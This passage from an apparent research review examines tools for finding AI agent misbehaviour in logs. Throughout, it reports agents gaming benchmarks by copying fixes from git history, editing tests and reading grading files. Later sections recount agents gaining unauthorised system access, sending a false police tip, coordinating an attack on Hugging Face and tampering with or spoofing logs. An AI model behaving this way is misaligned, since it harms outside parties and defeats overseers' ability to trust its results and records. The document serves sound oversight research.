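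RISSAD needs fewer labels because it spreads each one to similar points. Deng and Brown (2021), in *RISSAD*, have the user mark some anomalies, which the program sorts into clusters. It then gives every unlabelled point two scores. The isolation score is higher for points that are easy to separate from the rest of the data. The similarity score depends on the distance from the centre $\mu_i$ of an anomaly cluster:

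$$SS_i(x) = e^{-(x-\mu_i)^2}$$

The program labels a point as an anomaly if a weighted average of the two scores is above an upper threshold, and as normal if the average is below a lower threshold. A decision tree trained on all the labels produces readable rules. The user can highlight the points that match a rule, correct any mistakes and run the process again.

Similarity falls quickly with distance, from 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.02 at a distance of 2. If the analyst has marked only `git show` actions, an action that copies from a newer release of the library might be at a distance of 2 from them and have an isolation score of 0.4. The average of the two scores, weighted equally, is 0.21. If the lower threshold is 0.3, the program would label this action as normal although nobody has looked at it, and the decision tree would learn from that label.

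RISSAD weights these automatic labels by how reliable they seem, but it always gives the user's own labels the full weight of 1, so a hesitant click counts as much as a confident one. Deng and Brown tested the method with simulated users on four existing datasets. In some cases, especially with few labels, it did worse than an unsupervised detector that ignored the labels.

In HILAD, the analyst judges whether a classifier bases its predictions on the right parts of the data. *A Reliable Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Deng, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which starts from a classifier already trained on labelled anomalies in sensor data. Such a classifier can correctly call a recording abnormal but base that prediction on a stretch in which nothing went wrong. HILAD highlights the moments that most influenced each prediction and clusters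 recordings that have similar shapes and similar highlights. The analyst then marks a cluster's highlights as correct (0) or spurious (1).

The program estimates the score of each unmarked cluster *i* from its neighbours *j*, weighted by their similarity $A_{ij}$:

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j A_{ij} S_j}{\sum_j A_{ij}}$$

A cluster whose neighbours are one spurious cluster with a similarity of 0.8 and one correct cluster with a similarity of 0.2 gets a score of 0.8. The scores can only separate clusters once the analyst has marked examples of both kinds. Deng and colleagues say that a single mark is enough to start this process, but a single "spurious" mark would make every connected cluster look spurious, because the average of one value is that value.

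HILAD then retrains the classifier. It adds random noise to the moments with spurious highlights, so the classifier has to rely on other evidence. Where the highlights were correct, it adds the noise to all the other moments instead.

Fifteen graduate students tried two versions, one in which they could mark only whole clusters and one in which they could also correct individual recordings. The second version produced significantly better accuracy and precision on both datasets, which suggests that labelling only whole clusters loses important information. Results on one dataset also varied a lot, which Deng and colleagues attributed to differences in human judgement.

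### Adapting these methods to agent logs

All four systems were designed for other kinds of data. ALARM's rules work because transactions have named fields, so a fraud analyst can understand a rule such as "balance between 60,000 and 75,000". The numbers in the vectors behind Hodoscope's map have no names, so nobody could interpret a rule about the 1,407th. To use such rules on agent behaviour, developers would first have to extract features people can understand, such as the tool the agent used, the type of file, and whether a saved change is later than the bug report.

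A label for copying would also have to cover both reading the repair and typing it in, and include the task. Labels from the same run shouldn't count as independent examples, because twelve labels on one agent that repeated itself are much less useful for training a detector than twelve labels on different runs.

Some of the mechanisms don't carry over to agent logs. In VIAL-AD the user can mark an empty region, and the program creates artificial data points there. On a t-SNE map an empty region has no clear meaning, as Theissler and colleagues acknowledge, and an invented point would not correspond to any agent action. HILAD's use of noise is also hard to adapt, because a sensor reading with a little noise is still plausible, but a command with random changes is a different command or a broken one. Replacing file names or deleting the agent's comments might work instead. HILAD would still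 need a classifier trained on labelled misbehaviour, and most agent logs don't have those labels.

### Tools that start from a question

Docent and Inspect Scout, which the earlier sections mentioned only briefly, ask for the analyst's judgement before the search instead of after it.

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, has a guided search in which the analyst describes a behaviour in plain language, such as "Cases where the agent repeatedly calls a missing utility." A language model samples some transcripts and proposes a rubric, a detailed set of criteria that an LLM judge applies to the rest. Transluce explains that people can easily recognise behaviour such as cheating but struggle to describe it precisely, and that LLM judges take rubrics literally. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about this work, adds that people find it hard even to agree on what counts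 as sycophancy.

Transluce no longer recommends refining rubrics as the main way to use Docent. In the newer version, the analyst edits an "Analysis Plan", a series of queries and reading steps. One step can ask a question about every transcript. Transluce describes a later step that clusters the answers, so actions unrelated to the question are left out. Hodoscope clusters the actions first, and the analyst then interprets the clusters.

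Transluce offers an assistant to "surface new behaviors" in response to broad requests, such as identifying the main reasons an agent fails on a benchmark. Zhong and colleagues therefore slightly overstate when they say that Docent assumes the investigator already has a behaviour in mind. But a search through failed runs would miss the agent in the two-digit-years task, which passed all 212 tests. A broader question, such as whether the agent did anything objectionable, would cover that run, but the answer would depend on which behaviour the model classifies as objectionable.

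The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. Users write "scanners", functions that take part of a transcript and return a readable result. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists refusals and badly configured environments among the problems that a scanner can detect. The simplest scanner is a prompt with a yes-or-no question. Meridian Labs gives an example that asks about reward hacking, but warns that it isn't a good prompt for detecting that behaviour. Users are supposed to refine a scanner on small samples and then check it more formally, including against human-labelled examples.

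The two approaches complement each other. The analyst could find the `git show` cluster in Hodoscope, then write a scanner to count how many runs used a later repair, because the map is poorly suited to counting. She probably wouldn't have thought to write the scanner without seeing the map.

### Turning verdicts into examples for a judge

Zhong and colleagues tested a simple way to pass on an analyst's findings. They used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In less than ten minutes, they picked six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters and added them to the prompt of an LLM judge. Most of the examples were raw tool calls, such as an edit that changed the expected result in a test, and most had a short comment. The original prompt already included an instruction to look for cheating.

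They report two measures, averaged over runs by three models. The first, AUC, is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. The second is the share of cheating runs the judge catches when the threshold is set to flag 5% of honest runs.

| Judge | AUC, original prompt | AUC, with examples | Caught at 5% false alarms, original prompt | Caught at 5% false alarms, with examples |
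|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 0.363 | 0.437 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.706 | 0.650 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 0.860 | 0.580 |

The examples helped the two weaker judges, although GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at the stricter threshold. But they made GPT-5.4-mini, the best judge, much worse. Out of 100 cheating runs, it would have missed 14 with the original prompt and 42 with the examples.

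Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples gave the stronger judges little new information and may have anchored them on particular kinds of cheating, so that they relied less on their own broader reasoning. The prompt included a note that the list was not exhaustive, but a model can follow examples more closely than a note like this.

Anchoring should have lowered the judge's scores for other kinds of cheating, but the same numbers could also arise if the examples raised its scores for honest runs. Several of the examples are edits to ordinary source code, such as a new internal flag, and after seeing these labelled as cheating, the judge could give higher scores to harmless edits that look similar. The threshold would then have to rise to keep false alarms at 5%, and the judge would catch less cheating. Comparing the scores of honest and cheating runs under the two prompts would help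 to separate these explanations.

Zhong and colleagues also tried only one set of examples, all of which showed cheating. An analyst could add some near misses, such as an agent that reads an old change to find out why a line exists. This might reduce false alarms, but it is untested. GPT-5.4-mini was the only judge set to a high level of reasoning, so its result may not reflect the model's strength alone.

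The comments may be more useful than the examples. One agent justified its code by saying it matched "historical tests". The analyst commented that "we do not have historical tests to maintain behavior on", so any such claim is false. A label alone would not have recorded this fact about the environment, which a judge could apply to runs that look nothing like the example.

### How an early mistake can hide a region

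When verdicts affect what the analyst sees next, a mistake can protect itself from correction.

Suppose another cluster in the invented log has 60 actions in which agents install a newer release of the library they are repairing and read its source code. In 45 of them the agent is checking compatibility, but in the other 15 it copies the repair from the new release. The analyst opens five at random, finds all five harmless, and labels the whole cluster as acceptable. A random sample of five would miss all 15 copied repairs about 22% of the time.

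The detector now ranks that region low, so it shows her no more actions from there. She spends her time on the `git show` cluster, where the detector keeps improving as she adds labels. If she checks the detector against her own labels, it does very well, because none of them marks an install as abnormal. Next month the newer model might copy from new releases 300 times, and the detector would pass all of them.

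The anomalies an analyst finds early can narrow the search in the same way. RISSAD's similarity scores direct the user to points that resemble the anomalies already marked. This is efficient if there is only one kind of misbehaviour, but it leaves less time for examining other points.

The obvious remedy is to reserve part of the reviewing time for actions chosen at random rather than by the detector. How much this helps depends on where the sample comes from. A sample of 200 from the whole log has only about a 17% chance of including any of the 15 copies, whereas a sample of ten from the 55 unread actions in the dismissed cluster has a 97% chance. The analyst should probably do both. She can use small samples to check the clusters she has dismissed, and the large one to estimate how much of the whole log is misbehaviour without relying on her earlier labels. That estimate will be rough,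 because even if she finds no misbehaviour in 200 random actions, the true share could still be about 1.5%, or 240 actions.

These figures were calculated rather than measured in a trial with real analysts, and the calculation assumes that she recognises a copy when she sees one. If she reads only the installation command, she will call it harmless again. She needs to see what the agent did after each sampled action. It would also help if the display hid her earlier verdict until she had given a new one.

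## What analysts have found in real agent logs, and what was missed

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to search three real logs containing 63,703 actions in total. In each log, they found misbehaviour after reviewing at most 12 actions in less than ten minutes. In one case, they could also check their verdict without relying on anyone's opinion.

### A new flaw in Commit0

In the benchmark Commit0, an agent gets a real software project with code removed and has to write the missing code. But the project's git history still contained the original code.

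Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on this benchmark. When they selected MiniMax-M2.5, a cluster of git-history actions turned red. They opened some of these actions and saw the same pattern each time, in which the agent browsed the history, found the saved changes with the original code and copied it. They reported the flaw to the benchmark's maintainers, who merged the history into a single change so that the older versions disappeared. Five models then got lower scores in a rerun:

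| Model | Score before the repair | Score after | Tasks lost, if there are 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2 |

The rerun is stronger evidence than the analysts' reading of the log, because that reading could be wrong. An agent might look through old changes to learn how the project is organised, then write the code itself. The repair removes the history but keeps the same models and tasks, so if the agents had only been browsing, their scores should have stayed about the same. The benchmark scores the rerun automatically, so the results don't depend on the analysts' opinion.

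Running times also rose after the repair, from 376 to 1,404 seconds for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 826 to 2,947 seconds for MiniMax-M2.1. Increases like these would be expected if both models had been skipping most of the work.

The evidence about the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark has 16 tasks and that these models lost only two tasks each. If a model had a 25% chance of passing each task, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 tasks, so a loss of two would be unremarkable. (This probably overstates the noise, since a model will reliably pass some tasks and reliably fail others.) The fall in all five models' scores is stronger evidence, unless Zhong and colleagues used falling scores to identify the models they call affected. They give new scores only for those models. The new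 scores of the other ten would help show how much a score moves without copying.

If the smaller falls are real, the map showed only part of the problem, because the git-history cluster stood out only for MiniMax-M2.5 and at least four other models had also gained from the history. The rerun confirms that access to the history raised the scores, but it can't show which individual actions were copying, so an analyst still has to judge whether a particular `git log` was innocent.

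The flaw was new, but Jacob Kahn had reported a similar loophole in SWE-bench in September 2025, and an analyst who knew about it would have recognised a cluster of git-history actions at once. The copying was also common enough in MiniMax-M2.5's log that someone reading actions at random would have found a git-history action after about six on average. Nobody had looked at the log with that possibility in mind, and the display may have helped mainly by getting someone to look.

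### Two rediscoveries

In the second log, GPT-5 attempted ordinary SWE-bench tasks and the impossible versions from ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues compared about 7,000 actions on the ordinary tasks with about 26,000 on the impossible ones. They found several separate clusters of cheating, in which the agent changed what a test expected, wrote code that treated the tested case specially, or added hidden variables so that repeated calls would return different answers. The search required inspecting 12 actions. The ImpossibleBench researchers had originally found the same patterns by reading whole trajectories.

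In the third log, IQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated copies of SWE-bench that exposed future fixes. Comparing it with four other models revealed a cluster of `git log` actions, which made up 79 of the model's 4,006 actions (2.0%). Including `git show`, which Zhong and colleagues also count as misbehaviour in their later tests, raises the total to 132.

Neither rediscovery comes with a repair and a rerun, so other evidence has to support the verdicts:

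| Log | Check apart from the analysts' opinion | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Scores fell after the repair | Which actions were copying, and how much four of the models gained |
| ImpossibleBench | No agent can pass the tasks honestly | Which action in a passing run was the cheat, unless it edited a test |
| IQuest on SWE-bench | Others had already reported the exploit | How many of the 79 actions led to a copied repair, and the effect on the score |

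ImpossibleBench is good for checking edits to tests, because its tasks give an agent no legitimate reason to edit them. It is less useful for checking changes to ordinary source code. Zhong and colleagues concede that the other forms of cheating are hard to judge with a fixed rule, so they relied on their own reading to judge special cases and hidden variables.

The comparison was also unusually favourable. The analysts could select a group of tasks that they knew were all designed to be impossible to pass without cheating, whereas someone investigating a new model has no such group.

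Zhong and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves. Two of them, Zhong and Raghunathan, had written ImpossibleBench with Nicholas Carlini, so they knew what cheating on it looks like. The team describes the rediscoveries as blind, but doesn't explain how they kept their knowledge of these exploits out of the search. The ten minutes of reviewing also exclude the time it took to choose a useful comparison, prepare the map and confirm the finding. An analyst who has never seen the tool or the benchmark would probably need longer, and might not recognise the problem.

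### Why successful searches don't give a miss rate

The three case studies show that analysts can quickly find serious misbehaviour with this kind of display. The finding on Commit0 also corrected published scores. It is unclear from these studies how much the analysts missed.

To calculate a miss rate, one needs to know the total amount of misbehaviour in the log, including the kinds nobody noticed. Suppose an analyst finds two kinds of cheating. Her report would read the same whether the log contained two kinds or twenty. If she then writes rules for those two and counts the matches, she learns how common they are but nothing about any kinds she missed.

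Failed searches are also less likely to become case studies. Zhong and colleagues report a find in each of three logs, but not how many red areas turned out to be harmless, or whether they tried the display on other logs and found nothing. Their results would be stronger evidence for the display if these were the first three logs anyone tried than if they were the best three of thirty.

Two analysts who search the same log separately can roughly estimate how many kinds of misbehaviour they both missed. If one finds eight kinds, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. They have found ten between them, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The calculation assumes that every kind is equally easy to find and that the analysts search independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because some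 kinds will be hard for everyone to find and two people using the same map will click on the same red areas. The true number left is therefore probably higher, but the estimate would still be more informative than a list of finds alone.

### When the display relies on an automated reviewer

Hodoscope colours its display using counts of actions and leaves the judgement to the analyst. Some other displays include a machine's judgement from the start. Pal and Mueller (2026) present one in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* for overseeing FARS, a system that designs experiments, runs them and writes papers about them without human help. FARS produced more than 166 papers in over 417 hours from 12 February 2026, and Pal and Mueller analysed the first 103.

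The display places papers on similar subjects close together and colours them by review score. PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewer, scored 75.7% of the papers between 5.0 and 6.0. A language model extracts weaknesses from the reviews, and other views show which weaknesses occur together and how they change over time. Pal and Mueller found that the reviewer criticised low-scoring papers more often for weak comparisons with earlier methods, missing related work and insufficient statistics, and that later papers generally scored higher.

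These patterns are hard to interpret because the criticisms and the scores come from the same reviews. A link between them may only mean that the reviewer is consistent. Pal and Mueller checked and standardised the categories of weakness by hand, which helps the display represent the reviews correctly but doesn't establish that the reviews are right. The rising scores could mean that the research improved, or that FARS drifted towards subjects and styles that the reviewer scores more highly. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the machine-written papers and reviews may compound.

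The novelty measure has a similar weakness. It scores each keyword as 1 divided by its frequency in the collection, then averages the scores of each paper's keywords. A paper whose three keywords have frequencies of 1, 2 and 10 gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. A keyword that appears only once raises the score whether it names a new idea or is an unusual phrase for an old one.

An analyst can still check some things independently. If the reviewer complains that a paper lacks a comparison with earlier methods, she can look for one in the paper. FARS also publishes its code and intermediate files, so she could rerun an experiment to check whether it reproduces the paper's numbers, which would be the nearest equivalent to repairing Commit0. The shifts between research themes don't depend on review scores, but they do depend on how a program groups the keywords. Judging whether a result matters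 to its field requires an expert, and no domain experts have yet evaluated the display.

The reviewer's mistakes could also affect which papers people read. Pal and Mueller suggest spending more effort on borderline papers than on the collection as a whole, which saves time if the scores are roughly right. But if a paper with an invented result received a respectable 5.6, dozens of others would have similar scores, and the analyst would have little reason to open it.

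### Activity outside the agent's own log

Even an analyst who reads the whole log can judge only what it contains. A log normally records the command an agent gave but may omit what the resulting program did. If an agent runs a script that reads 50 files and sends them to a server, the log may contain only one line, the command that ran the script.

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded agents from outside by running each one in an isolated virtual machine and logging its system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. The record covers every program the agent starts. In one run, the agent's own log contained a single action, a short piece of code for looking up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The system record contained 35 connections to Crossref. These were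 harmless, but an agent's log could omit an unauthorised upload in the same way.

Bühler and colleagues gave 77 tasks to three models and ran each task three times. They selected the 88 combinations of model and task in which all three runs passed every test, and two of them read a report on each combination. In 16 combinations (18%), at least one run included activity that the two readers considered unrelated to the task. In 6 (7%), the agent read the test files used for grading. In 2, it ran the solution script that came with the benchmark instead of working out the answer.

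A combination counted if even one of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs could be as low as 6 of 264, or 2%. All six combinations came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and made up 22% of its 27 combinations. The 7% is therefore an average across that model and two others that didn't do it at all in these runs.

"Unrelated activity" is a broad category too. In one flagged run, the agent was asked to find fabricated citations in a bibliography and searched the web for the suspicious ones. The task hadn't specified a web search, but many analysts would consider it reasonable, whereas reading the grading files is much harder to excuse.

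The reports support the same kind of comparison as the displays, with an agent's repeated attempts at one task as the groups. For each type of resource (commands, files and servers), AgentSpy calculates what proportion of a run's activity went to each resource *r*. If these proportions are $a_r$ in one run and $b_r$ in another, the similarity of the two runs is

$$\frac{\sum_r \min(a_r, b_r)}{\sum_r \max(a_r, b_r)}$$

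Suppose one run contacts Crossref 10 times and a second server twice, so the proportions are 5/6 and 1/6. Another run contacts only Crossref. Adding the smaller of the two runs' proportions for each server gives 5/6, and adding the larger gives 7/6. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a similarity of 0.71. A run that scores much lower than other runs of the same task is worth opening. In the citation task, two of the runs had a similarity of 0.67 in their commands, while the third, the one with the web searches, scored 0.36 against both.

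Like Hodoscope, this comparison has difficulty detecting common misbehaviour. If an agent reads the grading files in all three runs, the runs look alike and the similarity score stays high. The two authors could still catch this because they also read the list of files.

The study shows that a run can pass every test and still include behaviour a developer would object to. It is weaker evidence about what logs miss, because Bühler and colleagues don't count how many of the 16 cases an analyst could have found in the agent's own log. An agent that opens a grading file with an ordinary command, for example, will leave that command in the log. An analyst would want both the log and the list of files and servers, because the list doesn't show why the agent used them. Bühler and colleagues themselves went back to the log whenever they were unsure of the agent's intent.

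A complete record also doesn't guarantee detection. In a separate test, agents carried out planted malicious instructions in 18 runs, and AgentSpy's fixed rules caught 14 of them. In the other four, the agents made changes that would have done harm only at a later stage, so nothing in the run itself broke a rule.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had taken unintended actions on other people's systems. These incidents show what people overlook when they aren't testing a tool, but they include only cases that the companies discovered and disclosed.

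On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip said the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police say Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and they called the delay unacceptable. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that also dates the discovery to late September, along with the discovery of other incidents involving government systems.

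The police had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which limited the harm but also meant that no investigator called Anthropic about it. Anthropic had a transcript of the run and later concluded from it that the model seemed to be inventing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The instructions had forbidden logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

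A map like Hodoscope's would probably not have helped analysts find the false tip, because its summaries would omit that the form belonged to a real police department, and a single tip doesn't form a cluster. A direct search for forms sent to live government websites would have found the tip easily, but someone would have had to think of running that search.

### A review that left out some of the transcripts

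After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed transcripts from 141,006 test sessions in its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic's search of its transcripts missed a fourth incident, from January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* explains that Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. The search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found the incident about seven months after it happened.

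This is one of the few cases that allow an upper limit on the share of incidents a review caught. The first review found three of at least four incidents, so it caught at most 75%. The figure is rough because one more discovery would change it a lot, but the three finds alone would have given no limit.

The search had not returned the missing transcripts, so better reviewers or a better display would have made no difference. An analyst can guard against this by comparing the number of runs in the display with an independent count, such as one from billing records or the task scheduler's list.

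The title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows why people can't read every transcript by hand. At one transcript a minute, a person working full time would need about 4,000 years. A program has to choose which transcripts people see, and they won't see what it missed unless they sample from the ones it rejected.

An automated reviewer can also read the right transcript and accept the model's explanation. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, one monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms, but a gap that large suggests the reasoning was persuasive. Analysts could try judging an action before reading the agent's reasons for it.

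### How investigators read the Hugging Face logs

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review involved far more agents. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of them on a difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

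Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually high rate limits, which let them send many requests to a language model in a short time and so analyse the data quickly. To read the messages alone, each of the three would have had to read about 3,900 a day, so language models presumably did much of the first reading. That was probably unavoidable, but it means that the investigators relied partly on a model to select what was worth their attention.

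They also already knew that an attack had taken place, who the target was and roughly when it happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their work shows that people can reconstruct a complicated episode from logs after somebody has noticed it, but it provides little evidence that anyone would have noticed the message board by browsing.

On a display, hundreds of agents posting to a shared board would have formed a large cluster, and an analyst who compared these runs with earlier runs of the same kind would probably have seen it in red. But a map of separate actions wouldn't have shown which message led which agent to act, and that was a large part of what the investigators wanted to know.

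The transcripts were also unreliable. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set on 15 and 16 August, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that agents had tried to tamper with logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An analyst may be unable to detect a falsified transcript just by reading it. She would need a second record of the same run, made somewhere the agent couldn't write to.

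## Tests against substitute answer keys

A list of successful finds can't show how much an analyst missed. Measuring that requires the correct answers, which agent logs don't include, so researchers use substitutes. They can write fixed rules to detect misbehaviour somebody has already described, plant misbehaviour in a log and check whether a method finds it, or replace the analyst with a program whose knowledge and mistakes they control. Experts can also judge a sample of cases, as 15 critical-care specialists did in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011), but then the answer key depends on human judgement again.

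### Rules as the key

Zhong and colleagues used rules to test Hodoscope's suggested reading order. In each of their three logs, they chose a target group whose runs they knew contained misbehaviour and wrote a rule to recognise that misbehaviour.

| Log | Target group | Rule | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | `git log`, `git show`, or another git command that goes back to a particular saved change | 163 of 940 actions (17.3%) |
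| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on the impossible tasks | An edit to a test file | 297 of 26,375 (1.1%) |
| IQuest on SWE-bench | IQuest-Coder-V1 | `git log` or `git show` | 132 of 4,006 (3.3%) |

A program then goes down the reading order until it reaches an action that matches the rule. That action's position, called the rank to first hit, is the number of actions a reviewer would examine up to and including the first confirmed misbehaviour. Only an action that is itself misbehaviour counts, so a routine file search from a run in which the agent later cheated is not a hit.

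The team repeated this ten times per log. Each repetition used a new random seed, a new random half of each group's actions and a new t-SNE map, but the same summaries and vectors. The team also switched off parts of Hodoscope to see which ones mattered, and tried two other reading orders. One was random. For the other, the team fitted HDBSCAN, a standard clustering program, to the other groups' actions, then ordered the target actions, starting with those that belonged least clearly to any cluster.

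These are the average ranks, with standard deviations over the ten repetitions:

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | IQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| With cheaper models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN, tuned | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
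| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

Zhong and colleagues give no spread for three of the entries, presumably because the rank hardly varied.

Hodoscope's claimed 6- to 23-fold reduction in review effort comes from dividing the bottom row by the top one. The ratios are 6 / 1 = 6 for Commit0, 91 / 4 = 22.75 for ImpossibleBench and 29 / 3 = 9.7 for IQuest, which means reviewers read 5, 87 and 26 fewer actions, respectively. In the case studies, the team read up to 12 actions in under ten minutes, or about 50 seconds each. At that pace, the reading order saves about 4 minutes on Commit0, 73 on ImpossibleBench and 22 on IQuest, before subtracting the time needed to prepare the map.

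### What random order should give

The claimed saving depends on the random ranks, and a short calculation can check them. Suppose that *N* actions in random order include *m* hits. The hits divide the other *N* − *m* actions into *m* + 1 stretches, with one before the first hit, one after the last, and one between each pair of neighbouring hits. The order is random, so all the stretches have the same average length, (*N* − *m*)/(*m* + 1). The reader goes through one stretch and then reaches the first hit, so the expected rank is

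$$\frac{N-m}{m+1} + 1 = \frac{N+1}{m+1}$$

With a single hit among nine actions, for example, the expected rank is 10 / 2 = 5, the middle of the list.

The formula gives 941 / 164 = 5.7 for Commit0, 26,376 / 298 = 88.5 for ImpossibleBench and 4,007 / 133 = 30.1 for IQuest. The measured ranks were 6, 91 and 29, so the baseline is sound. (Each repetition used only half of the actions, but halving both *N* and *m* barely changes the result.)

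The rule counts `git show` actions as hits, as well as `git log` actions. If only IQuest's 79 `git log` actions counted, the expected rank would be 4,007 / 80, or about 50.

Misbehaviour was so common on Commit0 that the random rank was only 6. No method can have a rank below 1, so no reading order could improve on random by more than a factor of six. Results on Commit0 therefore can't distinguish a very good method from a fairly good one.

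Zhong and colleagues also express each rank as a share of the target group. On Commit0, they give rank 1 as 0.11%, or 1 / 940. But each repetition searched only about 470 actions, so the reviewer would have read 0.21% of that list. All these shares should be about twice as large, though still tiny.

### Which parts of Hodoscope matter

Comparing groups is Hodoscope's central idea, but it makes a big difference on only one of the three logs. Without it, the average rank goes from 4 to 62 on ImpossibleBench, stays at 1 on Commit0, and goes from 3 to 4 on IQuest, a change within the spread.

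Even the average of 62 is uncertain. A standard deviation of 72 over ten repetitions gives a standard error of about 23, so the true average could plausibly be from about 20 to over 100. The standard deviation is larger than the average, so some repetitions must have reached a hit early and others very late.

Ranking by the target group's own density might work for git commands because their summaries are nearly identical and form tight clusters. Edits to tests, though, are only 1.1% of the actions on the impossible tasks, and much routine activity is probably denser. If the misbehaviour is repetitive, an analyst with only one group of runs may therefore do better than Hodoscope's design suggests.

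Summaries matter most on IQuest, where the rank without them is 31, no better than random. Density matters in all three logs. An order that ignores density and only spreads its picks across the map does worse than random on average in each log. It probably picks isolated points early, and most of those are harmless.

HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope even though Zhong and colleagues used the answer key to tune its minimum cluster size separately for each log, which would be impossible without labels. The best values were 128, 256 and 2. On IQuest, its rank was 87, three times worse than random. Zhong and colleagues point out that HDBSCAN flags actions that don't fit the other groups' clusters but can't distinguish a one-off oddity from an action that the target group repeats. Hodoscope's density difference favours repeated actions.

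The test does not compare Hodoscope with a simpler method, which is to list the commands that each model uses more often than the others do. If the other models rarely run `git log`, such a list might put it near the top for IQuest without any summaries, vectors or maps. The list would probably do worse on ImpossibleBench, where the agent edits tests with the same command it uses for all other edits. Without this comparison, it is hard to say how much of the saving on the two git logs requires Hodoscope.

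Replacing the default models with cheaper ones from 2024 left the ranks about the same. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and an older OpenAI model produced the vectors. The method therefore doesn't seem to need a summariser as capable as the agents under review.

All these spreads come from resampling the same three logs. Two random halves of a log share about half of their actions, so the ten repetitions are not independent. A spread of ±1 therefore doesn't mean that the rank in a new log would be within one or two of 4.

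### After the first hit

Hodoscope's advantage is smaller by another measure, the number of rule matches among the first 20 suggestions:

| Log | Hodoscope | Random order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| IQuest | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

This is partly because the reading order is designed to spread picks across the map. Zhong and colleagues don't report counts for longer lists because they consider such counts a poor measure of a method that diversifies on purpose.

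But it makes the first hit very important. On IQuest the first hit comes at about position 3, and the next 17 suggestions contain only about 0.3 more hits on average. If the analyst passes over a `git log` command at position 3, as the LLM judge did when Zhong and colleagues showed it one without background, she probably won't see another in the first 20. Passing over a hit matters less on the interactive map, because the whole cluster stays visible.

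The test can't show how often this would happen, because nobody read the lists. A rule marked each hit as soon as it came up, which is equivalent to having a reviewer who recognises every case. The same team calls human supervision "the most robust and reliable ground truth we have" for new kinds of reward hacking in *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), a post announcing the tool, but the test did not include any.

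Zhong and colleagues also calculate that the suggested actions before the first hit contain only 2% to 5% as much text as one average transcript. An analyst would have to read more than that to learn whether an agent copied a repair, because she would also need to read what the agent did next.

### Knowing the answer in advance

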